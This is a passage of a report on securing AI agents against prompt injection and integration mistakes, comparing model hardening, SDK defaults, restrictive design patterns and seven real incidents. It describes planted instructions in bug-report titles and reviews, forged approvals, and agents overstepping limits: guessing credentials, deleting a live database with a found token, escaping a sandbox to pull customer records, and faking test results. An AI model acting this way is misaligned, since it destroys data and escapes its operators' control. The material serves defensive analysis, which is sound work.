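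However, real attempts are seldom independent. If an attacker sends the same text again, the model will often respond the same way. In the seven-model test by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 35 of the 42 combinations of model and attack succeeded either every time or never, though the shared conversation may have contributed to that. In the extreme case where 1% of attack texts always work and the rest never do, an attacker who repeats one randomly chosen text 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who tries 100 different texts has about a 63% chance.

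An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. This is harder for an attacker who gets no feedback, such as someone who plants a comment and never sees the agent's response. The defender can also react. A company that blocks an account after three suspicious messages prevents the other 97 attempts, unless the attacker can easily open new accounts.

Dependence also changes how the damage is spread across victims. Suppose 100 customers' assistants read the same poisoned review, and each has a 1% chance of following it. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one customer is harmed, usually alone. If the assistants all run the same model and respond identically, there is a 1% chance that all 100 are harmed. The average number of victims is one in both cases, but the second is much harder for a company to plan for. That risk comes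 with having one model serve many applications.

A useful test would therefore report whether an attacker succeeds at all within a given number of tries. OpenAI does this for jailbreaks, using attackers that adapt over several turns and giving the model credit only if it resists every attempt, but the 99.79% for indirect injection is an average. Claude's 0.41% indicates very strong protection if it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, 200 independent attempts would give an attacker a 56% chance of at least one success.

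### What defence training can cost

A model can resist every attack by refusing every task, so its resistance means little without a measure of its usefulness. Li and Zhao tested small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They included no real attacks but added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results. They also separately checked the agent's first step, when nothing suspicious had reached the agent and the defence had no reason to interfere.

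| Model and defence | Valid first step | Tasks completed | Harmless texts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 96.9% | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B, no defence | 97.9% | 50.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 54.5% |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 36.1% |

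The last column comes from a separate test on harmless technical documentation that contained security terms. StruQ mostly damaged the models' ability to format tool calls correctly, while SecAlign made them refuse to use tools at all. Li and Zhao conclude that the models had learned to react to surface patterns. They also argue that early failures cascade, because the harness retries and the model fails in the same way until it runs out of steps.

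That explanation fits Mistral with SecAlign, which completed one of 97 tasks. It doesn't fit Llama with StruQ, which failed at the first step in 77% of tasks but eventually completed 80% of them. The completion rates are also a generous measure of usefulness, because "completed" may mean only that the agent stopped in time. For every model, completed tasks and timeouts add up to exactly 100%, with no separate category for tasks the agent finished with the wrong answer.

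Meta SecAlign looks much better than the older defences, and its results contradict the paper's broad claim that defence training ruins agents. But the apparent loss of one percentage point doesn't isolate the effect of the defence, because Li and Zhao compare Meta SecAlign, which is based on Llama 3.1, with an undefended Llama 3. The 0.2% refusal rate also can't come from the 61 harmless texts the paper describes, because a single refusal among them would be 1.6%.

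Li and Zhao also report that defence training made the models less secure. Undefended Llama 3 refused 82.7% of the attacks in a deliberately difficult set, compared with 37.4% for StruQ and 26.7% for SecAlign. But the test counts only refusals as successes, while these defences train a model to ignore a planted instruction and get on with the user's task, which is usually the best response. Many of the attacks also seem closer to jailbreaks than to planted text in a tool result. The result is a good reason not to rely on these defences for every kind of attack, but weak evidence that they make planted instructions more dangerous.

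Larger models seem to lose less usefulness when hardened. GPT-6 Astra's training rewarded it for completing legitimate tasks as well as for resisting attacks, and OpenAI does not describe a collapse like Mistral's. Some loss remains, as with the Claude models that may disregard a genuine system message. Forged approvals like Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's pose a harder trade-off because a model that rejects every unverified approval also rejects genuine ones it cannot verify.

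### What hardening does for each mistake

Hardening the model helps least with the worst cases of role misassignment, because training on an instruction hierarchy assumes that roles are labeled correctly. A classifier that reads reviews before the harness adds them to the prompt would work regardless of the role they are assigned. But a builder who knows enough to install one could probably also move the reviews to a tool result, which takes less work.

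Hardening the model makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it doesn't limit the damage that overbroad permissions allow when one does. Suppose a new model cuts successful attacks on the shop from 18 a year to one. If the order tool has full access, that one attack can still empty the order table. With a tool that can only read the current customer's orders, each of the old model's 18 attacks would expose at most one customer's orders through that tool.

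Broad access is dangerous even when nobody is attacking. In tests where Claude operated a computer through its screen, Anthropic gave its models tasks behind a login page but no password. Anthropic reports that all its production models tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in every test. Some of its training environments had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, and the company has removed them from future training. Resistance to planted instructions doesn't prevent this behaviour, because the model is pursuing the task its user gave it. The fault is the model maker's, but a builder can still contain it by keeping powerful credentials out of the agent's reach.

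When an application doesn't check its model's output, hardening the model reduces the number of malicious database queries and scripts it produces. But harmless output can still cause trouble. A customer might ask a coding assistant for an example of a web page with a script in it, and a good model should provide one. If the application inserts the reply as raw HTML, the browser will run the script instead of showing it. Refusing such requests would make the assistant less useful, while encoding the reply would make the browser show the script as text, so the customer would still get the example.

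Hardening the model helps most when the application has nothing to restrict or encode, as with Thacker's log reader or the shop assistant that repeats a false returns policy. These applications depend on the model's judgement, so a builder can do little beyond choosing a better model, labelling text correctly and checking important answers against a trusted record.

Hardening the model does not fix flaws that an attacker can exploit without it. Of the 221 flaws that Shen and colleagues collected from agent projects, 139 did not depend on prompts, the model or retrieval. A better model also would not have fixed the lookup service that gave out strangers' addresses.

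## What safer SDKs, APIs and protocols could change

Somebody has to write the ownership check that this lookup service lacked, because training a model can't add it. When the same flaw recurs across thousands of products, fixing it once in the SDK, API or protocol takes much less work than fixing it in each product. A safer default, meaning a setting or design that is secure unless the builder deliberately changes it, also protects builders who have never heard of the problem.

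Defaults work best when nearly every product needs the same behavior. For example, an SDK maker can be confident that a web page should not run a chatbot's reply as a script, but it can't know whether a particular shop wants its assistant to issue refunds.

### A default for each mistake

To prevent role misassignment, an API could have a separate field for outside text, and the harness could put web pages and retrieved documents there automatically. A builder would then have to make a deliberate effort to put a customer review in the system message. By contrast, OpenAI's legacy completions interface takes a single free-form prompt with no separation of roles, as GitHub notes in the documentation for its code scanner, CodeQL. A builder who uses that interface can't label any text with its correct role. Newer interfaces have a place for tool results, but they still accept whatever the builder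 puts in the system message. A safer chat component would also keep the conversation on the server and accept only the visitor's latest message from the browser.

To prevent overbroad permissions, new tools could be read-only by default, use short-lived credentials that carry only the current user's rights, and require a person's approval for any action that can't be undone. To prevent damage from unchecked output, chat components could escape every reply before displaying it, and tools that run generated code could default to a sandbox with no access to files, credentials or the network.

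Builders could override all of these, and some would need to. But an override appears in the code, so a reviewer is more likely to question it than to notice that a protection is missing.

### What the main products ship

Most of these protections already exist, but they are usually optional. In the AI SDK, a toolkit from the web company Vercel, a tool that includes code to execute runs automatically by default when the model calls it. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* explains how a builder can require approval for every use of a particular tool, or only for some uses, such as payments above a set amount.

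The SDK's standard chat pattern also rebuilds the conversation from messages that the browser sends each time, much like the plugins that accepted forged histories. The SDK rechecks the tool's inputs and the builder's approval policy before running an approved tool, but a visitor who controls the history could still forge an approval that passes both checks. To prevent this, the server can sign each approval request and later reject any approval that doesn't match the signed tool and inputs. But signing is off until the builder supplies a secret key, so that existing applications don't break, and the option still has "experimental" in its name.

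OpenAI's Agents SDK likewise leaves the builder to mark the tools that need approval. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* also describes automatic checks called guardrails. When several agents work in a chain, input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer. A builder who adds both might reasonably but wrongly assume that they cover the tool calls in between. OpenAI advises putting validation next to any tool that has side effects.

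Codex has an automatic reviewer for the actions its agent proposes, but applications that customers build with OpenAI's Agents SDK or API don't get it by default. Builders also add the approval handler in Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* themselves, and it can remember a user's approval for the rest of the session.

Vercel's Chat SDK is an exception, because its ready-made tools for changing data require approval unless the builder overrides this. Its developers could choose that default because they wrote the tools and knew what each one did. When a builder writes a tool, the SDK has little more than a name, a description and a function from which to set a default.

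The Model Context Protocol (MCP) tries to fill this gap with annotations, which are labels that a tool server attaches to its tools. By default, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can change data, may do so destructively and may interact with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The labels are only hints, because a malicious server can describe a destructive tool as read-only. Many servers omit them, and clients differ in how strictly they follow the defaults. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, describes how Codex uses the labels in deciding when to ask for approval. A client that followed the defaults strictly would ask about nearly every call to an unlabelled tool, which would soon tire its users, so developers have a practical reason to make clients less strict.

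A label on a single tool can't show whether the tool is dangerous in combination with others, which was the problem with Pynt's mail reader and command runner. Five proposals for new annotations or similar features were open in March 2026, and several could help. For example, if a label showed that a tool returns untrusted content, the client could tighten approvals for the rest of the session once the agent had used that tool. But according to the MCP project, developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want more labels than exist.

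About 17% of users have turned on GitHub's read-only mode, which gives a rough idea of how many people adopt a safer setting when it is optional. Many of the others presumably need an agent that can make changes, so they aren't all taking a needless risk. If read-only mode were the default, users who need write access would have to switch it off, which would show how many of them there are.

Access to remote Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers has become somewhat safer. MCP guidance recommends that a client start with a few low-risk permissions and request more when the user first tries something that needs them. It describes using all-purpose permissions and bundling unrelated ones to avoid later prompts as common mistakes. The July 2026 version of MCP also requires clients to tie their credentials to the authorisation server that issued them. It lets a tool pause for user input without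 holding a connection open. Supabase, a database company quoted in the MCP announcement, wants to use this feature to have users confirm queries that would delete data.

| Safer default | What builders get today |
|---|---|
| Outside text has its own low-authority place | Current interfaces have a place for tool results, but the builder can still put outside text in the system message. Microsoft's Agent Framework gives text without a stated role the user role. |
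| The server keeps the conversation | AI SDK's standard pattern takes it from the browser. Signed approvals are optional. |
| New tools can only read | MCP clients should assume that unlabelled tools can do damage, but nothing in the protocol restricts those tools. |
| Credentials are narrow and expire quickly | MCP recommends narrow permissions at the start. AWS has narrowed AgentCore's default role and is previewing short-lived credentials for each agent. |
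| A person approves irreversible actions | Chat SDK does this for its own tools that change data. Builders have to switch it on in AI SDK, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Strands Agents. |
| Generated code runs in isolation | LangChain's PALChain refuses to run until the builder allows dangerous code, but supplies no sandbox. OpenClaw's main session runs outside its sandbox. |

OpenAI has added a safeguard to its own agents against leaking data through web addresses. As with Codex's reviewer, developers who build agents from components have to arrange this protection separately.

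### A check that needs no expertise

If a new default would break existing applications, a scanner can at least point out the mistake. CodeQL traces values through source code from where they enter a program to where they are used. In July 2026, GitHub added a CodeQL rule for JavaScript and TypeScript that raises an alert when a user-controlled value ends up in a system prompt.

GitHub's *System prompt injection* gives the example of an application that lets visitors choose the assistant's persona and pastes their choice into the system message. GitHub suggests either moving the choice to a user message or accepting only personas from a fixed list. The rule also covers tool descriptions, which builders may think of as documentation. The model reads these descriptions when it decides what to do, so an attacker who can edit one can steer the model.

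A builder can get an alert from CodeQL's prompt-injection rule without knowing about prompt injection or that the rule exists. The rule is part of the standard set of checks for JavaScript, and GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) says that new versions automatically reach everyone who uses code scanning on github.com. The builder still needs to have code scanning switched on and to act on the alert. GitHub rates the rule's precision as high, meaning it expects few false alarms. For Python, GitHub has added a prompt-injection query that it labels experimental.

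The rule should work well for a customer's name or persona that goes straight from a web form into the prompt. It is less likely to catch the shop's reviews, because the harness reads them from a database long after strangers wrote them. Its standard advice would also be only partly right for the reviews. The persona a customer chooses belongs in a user message, but a stranger's review placed there would appear to come from the customer, so reviews belong in a tool result.

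### The dispute over MCP's local servers

Some MCP tool servers run on the same computer as the client, which starts them by running a command from its configuration. The client and server then exchange messages through the server's standard input and output, a method called stdio. In April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about who is responsible when an attacker can influence the command that starts the server.

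OX Security argued that Anthropic's official SDKs run whatever command they receive, in every supported programming language, so developers take on the risk without knowing it. An application that lets outsiders change the configuration therefore lets them run commands on its machine. OX sent more than 30 reports to affected projects and ran commands on six live platforms. It estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable.

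According to OX, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intended, that the launch method was a secure default and that developers were responsible for sanitising what they passed to it. The MCP project's published policy on a related problem is similar. A server that a client has started can already run code on the computer, so the SDK doesn't protect either program from the other. Model Context Protocol documentation states that "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever runs local servers with reduced privileges. However, the policy is about malicious servers and clients and does not directly address applications that accept commands from strangers.

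OX's own list of ten affected products partly supports Anthropic. In six of them, the attacker went through the product's user interface, and four of those six attacks didn't require a login. A product that lets anonymous visitors choose which program its server starts has a serious flaw, whichever SDK it uses. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, also considers the technical finding narrower than OX's headline suggests, after auditing an MCP server that Smimite's team wrote.

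When the makers of ten products misuse the same function, the function is probably too easy to misuse. Repairs also spread slowly. OX listed three of the ten products as patched, one as carrying a warning, and six only as "reported". A change to the SDKs would have reached all ten through an ordinary update.

In its technical account, OX Security suggested two changes to the SDKs. Developers could list the permitted commands in advance and let users choose among them, or the SDK could refuse to run arbitrary commands unless developers set an option with "unsafe" in its name. OX claimed that a fix in the SDKs would have protected millions of users instantly, which is too optimistic. A product that lets users add their own tool servers would stop working until its builder set the option, and would then be as exposed as before, although the builder would have been made to notice the danger.

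A list of permitted commands can also be bypassed. Flowise, a tool for assembling agents, already had one, and OX got around it because a permitted program could start other programs. OX concluded that filtering is not enough when the underlying design can run any program. The same objection applies to OX's own proposal, unless the list specifies each command in full, including its options.

The protocol already had a rule for a related problem. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed that any client offering one-click installation must show the user the exact command and get explicit consent before running it. The project adopted this proposal, and its guidance also recommends, but doesn't require, running local servers in a sandbox. Asking for consent helps people who install a server on their own laptop, but it can't protect an online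 platform when the attacker is the user giving consent.

The announcement of the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describes stricter authorisation for remote servers but mentions no change to how clients start local (stdio) servers. However, the charter of the MCP project's Security Interest Group includes the isolation of stdio servers and security defaults shared across the SDKs.

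Both sides are partly right about who is responsible. The builders of the exposed products should not have accepted commands from strangers, and no SDK could have made that safe without a sandbox. But Anthropic could have made the dangerous use of the function look dangerous without much inconveniencing developers who always start the same server. The present design is hard to defend as a "secure default" because the function gives no warning and the sandbox is optional.

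### Designs that limit the agent

A setting can restrict a tool or a role, but the agent still reads untrusted text and then decides what to do next. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose six patterns for restructuring agents so that untrusted text they have read cannot trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern gives up some generality.

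| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Requests the builder didn't foresee |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | The ability to change course after reading something |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents |
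| Dual LLM | One model has the tools and another reads the untrusted text | Decisions that depend on the details of that text |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program first, and the program then handles the data | The ability to judge intermediate results and try again |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Details of the request that would have helped with the reply |

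The dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, shows how this works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the accountant's address in a long email thread and send the latest invoice there.

1. A privileged model, which can use tools, reads the user's request but not the emails. It decides that it needs an address from the thread.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the thread and extracts the address.
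3. Ordinary software called an orchestrator stores the address and gives the privileged model only a placeholder for it.
4. The privileged model tells the mail tool to send the invoice to the placeholder. The orchestrator fills in the real address as the tool runs.

An instruction planted in the thread can't make the assistant delete mail or forward other files, because the quarantined model that reads it has no tools and the model with the tools never sees it. But it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the invoice would then go to the attacker. The builder could prevent this by accepting only addresses from the user's contacts, which is an ordinary check on model output.

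The separation also makes the agent less useful to honest users. If someone writes in the thread that the accountant has left and a colleague has taken over, an ordinary agent might notice and ask the user what to do. The privileged model has only a placeholder, so it can't react. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect email assistants to lose little usefulness, because they shouldn't take new instructions from emails anyway. The loss would be greater for a user who wants the assistant to do whatever the landlord asks by email.

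The loss can be considerable in a data analysis tool. An agent that answers questions from a database normally checks the result of its query and tries another if something is missing. If the model isn't allowed to read data from the database, it can still write one query and a program to chart the result, but it can't check whether the chart answers the question. The shop's order lookup could use the action-selector pattern instead, since a short list of permitted actions covers what customers ask for.

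Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that these drawbacks exist but don't measure them. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured one in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, uses the code-then-execute pattern and records the source of each piece of data. Before each tool call, it checks whether the builder's policy allows data from that source to go to that destination. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, and someone has to write its policies.

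Restricting an agent can also save its users work. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands that can't reach anything important don't need approval. The figure doesn't show how many tasks failed because the sandbox blocked something. Still, for coding agents, isolation may reduce the risk that users tired of prompts approve commands carelessly.

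A framework maker could ship any of these patterns as a template, but the builder would still have to choose one. To do that, the builder needs to know what the task requires, such as whether the agent needs to change its plan halfway through.

### What older software suggests

People who favour safer defaults often cite the decline of SQL injection. Parameterised queries made the safe method about as easy as the unsafe one, and many web frameworks now use them automatically. But many database libraries still accept commands that programmers assemble by joining strings. LlamaIndex's connections to vector stores contained ordinary SQL injection flaws in 2025, decades after the remedy became available. The decline probably owes a lot to frameworks that made parameterised queries the normal way to write a query.

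Template engines went through a similar change. Early ones inserted text into web pages unchanged, so programmers had to remember to escape each value. Many later frameworks escape values by default and require an explicit exception for raw HTML. Jinja2 leaves automatic escaping off by default, but Flask, a web framework built on Jinja2, turns it on for HTML templates, so programmers who keep Flask's defaults get the protection without having to choose it.

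These histories don't isolate the effect of defaults, because scanners, browsers and training improved during the same years. Experiments with programmers provide cleaner evidence. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar and colleagues had 256 Python developers attempt common encryption tasks, each with one of five libraries. Some of the libraries were designed to be simple and offered few choices, which kept developers from choosing insecure settings.

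But developers with simple libraries still struggled when the documentation was poor or lacked examples, or when the library had no feature for a related job such as storing keys safely. In about 20% of the tasks where the code worked, the developer believed it was secure when it wasn't. An agent SDK with a safe approval feature could fail in the same way if its examples left out the secret key or its guardrails covered less than builders assumed.

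In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students a programming task that involved storing passwords. Half of them used a framework with built-in support for doing this securely. None of the ten students who had not been told to think about security stored the passwords securely, whichever framework they used. Ten students are too few for a precise rate, but the result suggests that builders may not use an SDK's protections if they have to switch them on themselves.

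Builders also turn off protections that are on by default. Android, for example, checks that an encrypted connection leads to the right server. *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* (Fahl et al., 2012) examined 13,500 popular free apps and found that 1,074 (8%) contained code that could expose their connections to interception, often because it accepted any certificate. Developers may disable such a check to get a test server working, then forget to restore it. ChuanhuChatGPT's developers also switched off sanitising for the HTML that its model wrote. Many builders will override a default that gets in their way too often, so the makers of agent SDKs need to know which tasks builders actually do before restricting those tasks.

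No published trial appears to have given comparable groups of builders agent SDKs with different defaults and then compared the security of what they built. Such a trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask builders to make the shop's assistant, give half of them an SDK in which new tools are read-only, and count how many order tools end up with full access. They would also have to record how many builders overrode the default and whether they had a reason to. The closest evidence from agents is that the plugin maker moved its conversation history to the server without requiring any work from the sites' owners.

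## Which remedy would have stopped the recorded incidents

Without such a trial, the next best test is to ask which single change would have prevented each incident that did real damage. Companies or journalists have described seven such incidents from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail to try this. In all seven, people outside a laboratory lost data, service or privacy, which excludes researchers' demonstrations such as PromptArmor's attack on Cowork.

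### Stolen keys to connected systems

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used it alongside Salesforce, where it keeps its support cases. In August 2025, thieves used the chatbot's credentials to get into Cloudflare's Salesforce account. Cloudflare (2025) worked out from its logs that they looked around for several days, then copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support tickets. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse.

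At least 700 organisations were victims, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. Wealthsimple, a Canadian investment company, said the data accessed included customers' government IDs and social insurance numbers.

The break-in began at Salesloft, which owns Drift. An intruder had access to one of its GitHub accounts from March to June, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that linked the chatbot to customers' systems. When CyberScoop reported these findings, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. The intruder used the tokens directly, so the behavior of the chatbot's model made no difference.

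Short-lived OAuth access tokens give little protection when the thief also has a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both access and refresh tokens.

Narrow access helped in one part of the campaign. The thieves also stole tokens for Drift's email feature, but these could open only the mailboxes specifically connected to Drift. A chatbot that passes on visitors' messages probably doesn't need to export every support case, although some customers may have used features that required this.

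In April 2026, a break-in at another AI company exposed customers of Vercel, the maker of the AI SDK. Vercel (2026) traced it to Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one of its employees used. The attacker took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and read environment variables that Vercel classed as non-sensitive, from a reportedly limited group of customer projects. Trend Micro now dates the start to about February 2026, when malware infected Context.ai. Again, the attacker did not need to fool a model. The employee's account gave access to much more of Vercel's systems than using an AI tool required.

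### A poisoned update to a coding agent

Attackers apparently did fool a model in an attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent. In February 2026, someone published an altered version of its command-line package that installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. OpenClaw is not malware, so the damage was small, but the same update could have installed something much worse.

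The attacker had a stolen publishing token, probably obtained through an AI assistant that Cline used to sort bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and the harness pasted its title into the assistant's prompt. The assistant could also run commands on a system that shared stored files with the job that published new releases. Security researcher Adnan Khan had publicly described this weakness about a week earlier. Cline switched the assistant off but failed to cancel the exposed token.

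The builder made all three mistakes in this case. The harness treated a stranger's text as part of the builder's request, the assistant had far more access than it needed to sort reports, and the system ran the commands the assistant wrote.

### Agents that deleted live systems

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes an April 2026 incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found a token for Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds, along with the backups on the same volume.

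On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway had recovered the missing data by the following Monday, according to an announcement by Crane that Tom's Hardware reproduced.

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. Cursor's instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands on the code repository unless the user asked, and the project had safety rules of its own. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake will usually produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

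The two companies also disagree about the token. PocketOS had created it to manage web domains, but it could do anything in the company's Railway account. Crane complains that Railway doesn't offer narrower tokens. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says it does offer tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced one with more access than the work needed.

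A narrower token of this kind might not have saved the database. If the domains belonged to the live site, the token would have had to cover the live environment, so it probably could still have deleted the database there. PocketOS needed a token that allowed changes to domains and nothing else.

Railway's website already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. After the incident, Railway added the same delay to the API. This safer default would have protected PocketOS regardless of what the model did or how broad the token was, and customers didn't have to install anything to get it.

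Such protections can still have gaps. A Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, complained in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that Railway's built-in agent had deleted a database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error. According to Abdelwahab's article, this agent holds every destructive change for the user to review. If the complaint is accurate, either that safeguard failed or the user approved the change without understanding it.

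Amazon had a similar accident in its own cloud in 2025. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes how a coding agent that was troubleshooting a live system decided to delete and rebuild part of it. A service that AWS customers use to analyse their costs was down for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and called the outage user error rather than an AI failure.

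### Two exposed systems

Sears Home Services exposed 3.7 million records, including customer details and conversations, through an AI customer service system, with no attacker involved. Halamish and Tokarev attribute the leak to a database or API that anyone on the internet could reach. The chatbot gathered the data, but the exposure was an ordinary failure to restrict access to storage.

The intruder at WorkOS, a company that supplies infrastructure to software developers, was an AI agent. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that the agent first reached an internal sales tool on 25 October and retrieved customer records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS noticed the unusual number of queries that day and removed public access to the tool. A researcher later said the agent had been running security tests when it left its sandbox,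 and was never meant to contact WorkOS. The breach therefore required failures in both the sandbox, which did not contain the agent, and the sales tool, which gave it access.

Models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also broke into outside companies' systems, as TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recounts. The labs disclosed these cases in July and August 2026. The intrusions happened during the labs' own evaluations, so they are poor evidence about how application builders connect agents to tools.

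### Judging the remedies

| Incident | More resistant model | Correct roles | Narrower permissions | Output checks | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No. The thieves bypassed the model. | No | Would probably have limited the theft to fewer records | No | How much access customers' chatbots needed |
| Vercel | No. The attacker used an employee's account. | No | Would probably have limited how far that account led | No | How the attacker moved from the account to customers' settings |
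| Cline | Could have prevented it by ignoring the planted text | Might have helped, because the title arrived inside the builder's prompt | Would have prevented it. Sorting reports requires no commands. | Could have blocked the commands | Whether the attacker got the token this way |
| PocketOS | Resisting injection would not have helped. Better judgement might have. | No. The agent ignored rules that were already in place. | Would have prevented it if the token allowed only domain changes | Would have prevented it if a person had to confirm deletions | Whether a check would have recognised the request as destructive |
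| AWS | As for PocketOS | No | Would probably have prevented it | Might have prevented it, if someone else had to approve | How much the engineer or the agent contributed |
| Sears | No. The storage was open. | No | Would have prevented it by requiring a login | No | How the storage became public |
| WorkOS | A model that kept to its test might have prevented it | No | Would have prevented it by requiring a login | No | The operator's account is the main evidence that the agent escaped |

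Narrower permissions would have prevented or limited all seven incidents, while resistance to planted instructions would have helped only with Cline. Permissions come out so far ahead partly because of how the remedy is defined. Almost every theft or deletion requires access, so almost every one could have been smaller with less access. "Narrower permissions" also covers very different repairs here, from requiring a login on a database to issuing a token that can change only domains.

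Different people could have made those repairs, too. Cline's developers gave their assistant too much access, which is a clear builder's mistake. PocketOS stored a token with too many permissions, but Railway's design made that token the easiest one to create. At Sears and WorkOS, somebody left a system open to the internet, which would have been dangerous even without a language model. Counting all of these as integration mistakes would overstate the case against builders.

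The incidents represent several kinds of damage and are not a random sample, so the fact that only one involved a planted instruction is weak evidence about how much harm injection causes overall.

### Cyera's 188 cases without an attacker

Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security company Cyera, assembled a much larger collection of 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and forum threads about failures. They sorted the reports with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed and adjusted the results by hand. This left 344 cases of harm relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system did damage without an outside attacker.

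| Kind of incident | Cases |
|---|---|
| Weak access control, bypassed safeguards or extra privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| Silent errors, such as invented records or faked test results | 23 |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 |

These add up to 218, not 188. Some cases may appear in two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They also give the number of data exposures as 22 in one place and apparently 18 in another. And they write that PocketOS lost some data permanently, although Railway had recovered it a month before they published.

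The collection is also loosely defined. It includes robotaxis that froze in traffic and a trading agent that lost 62% of its money in 17 days, neither of which is a security failure in the usual sense. Halamish and Tokarev describe the 188 cases as involving corporate production environments, but one of their examples is a user's report that Claude Code deleted much of a personal computer's drive. They also include the Sears leak, though they attribute it to badly configured storage.

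Still, the deletions form a convincing pattern. Halamish and Tokarev attribute them overwhelmingly to coding agents that could act without confirmation. Training a model to resist planted instructions would not have prevented these deletions, because nobody had planted any. Requiring confirmation, narrowing access and making deletions reversible could have prevented or limited many of them. But Halamish and Tokarev give no comparable breakdown of the other 156 cases, and they excluded incidents with an attacker, so the collection can't show whether accidents or attacks do more harm.

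It can't reliably show a trend either. Only 27 of the cases date from January to November 2025, and the number then rises steeply. Halamish and Tokarev attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible, but people had probably also become quicker to post about failures.

Cyera has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a product called Agent Guardian, which it promoted in a series of articles including Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026). Halamish and Tokarev recommend extending companies' data-protection controls to agents and blocking dangerous actions as they happen, which is close to what their employer sells. The public reports behind the collection exist independently of Cyera, but its staff decided which reports counted and what had caused each incident.

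### What stays out of the record

Halamish and Tokarev think leaks and excessive access are heavily underreported, partly because a company may never notice that its agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger. Deletions and outages are harder to miss, and a rental firm with no bookings on a Saturday morning will complain in public. If Halamish and Tokarev are right, public records overrepresent deletions and outages relative to leaks, and probably understate the harm from planted instructions, which are often meant to steal data unnoticed.

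Even the companies with the most expertise can be slow to notice incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical until months after they happened.

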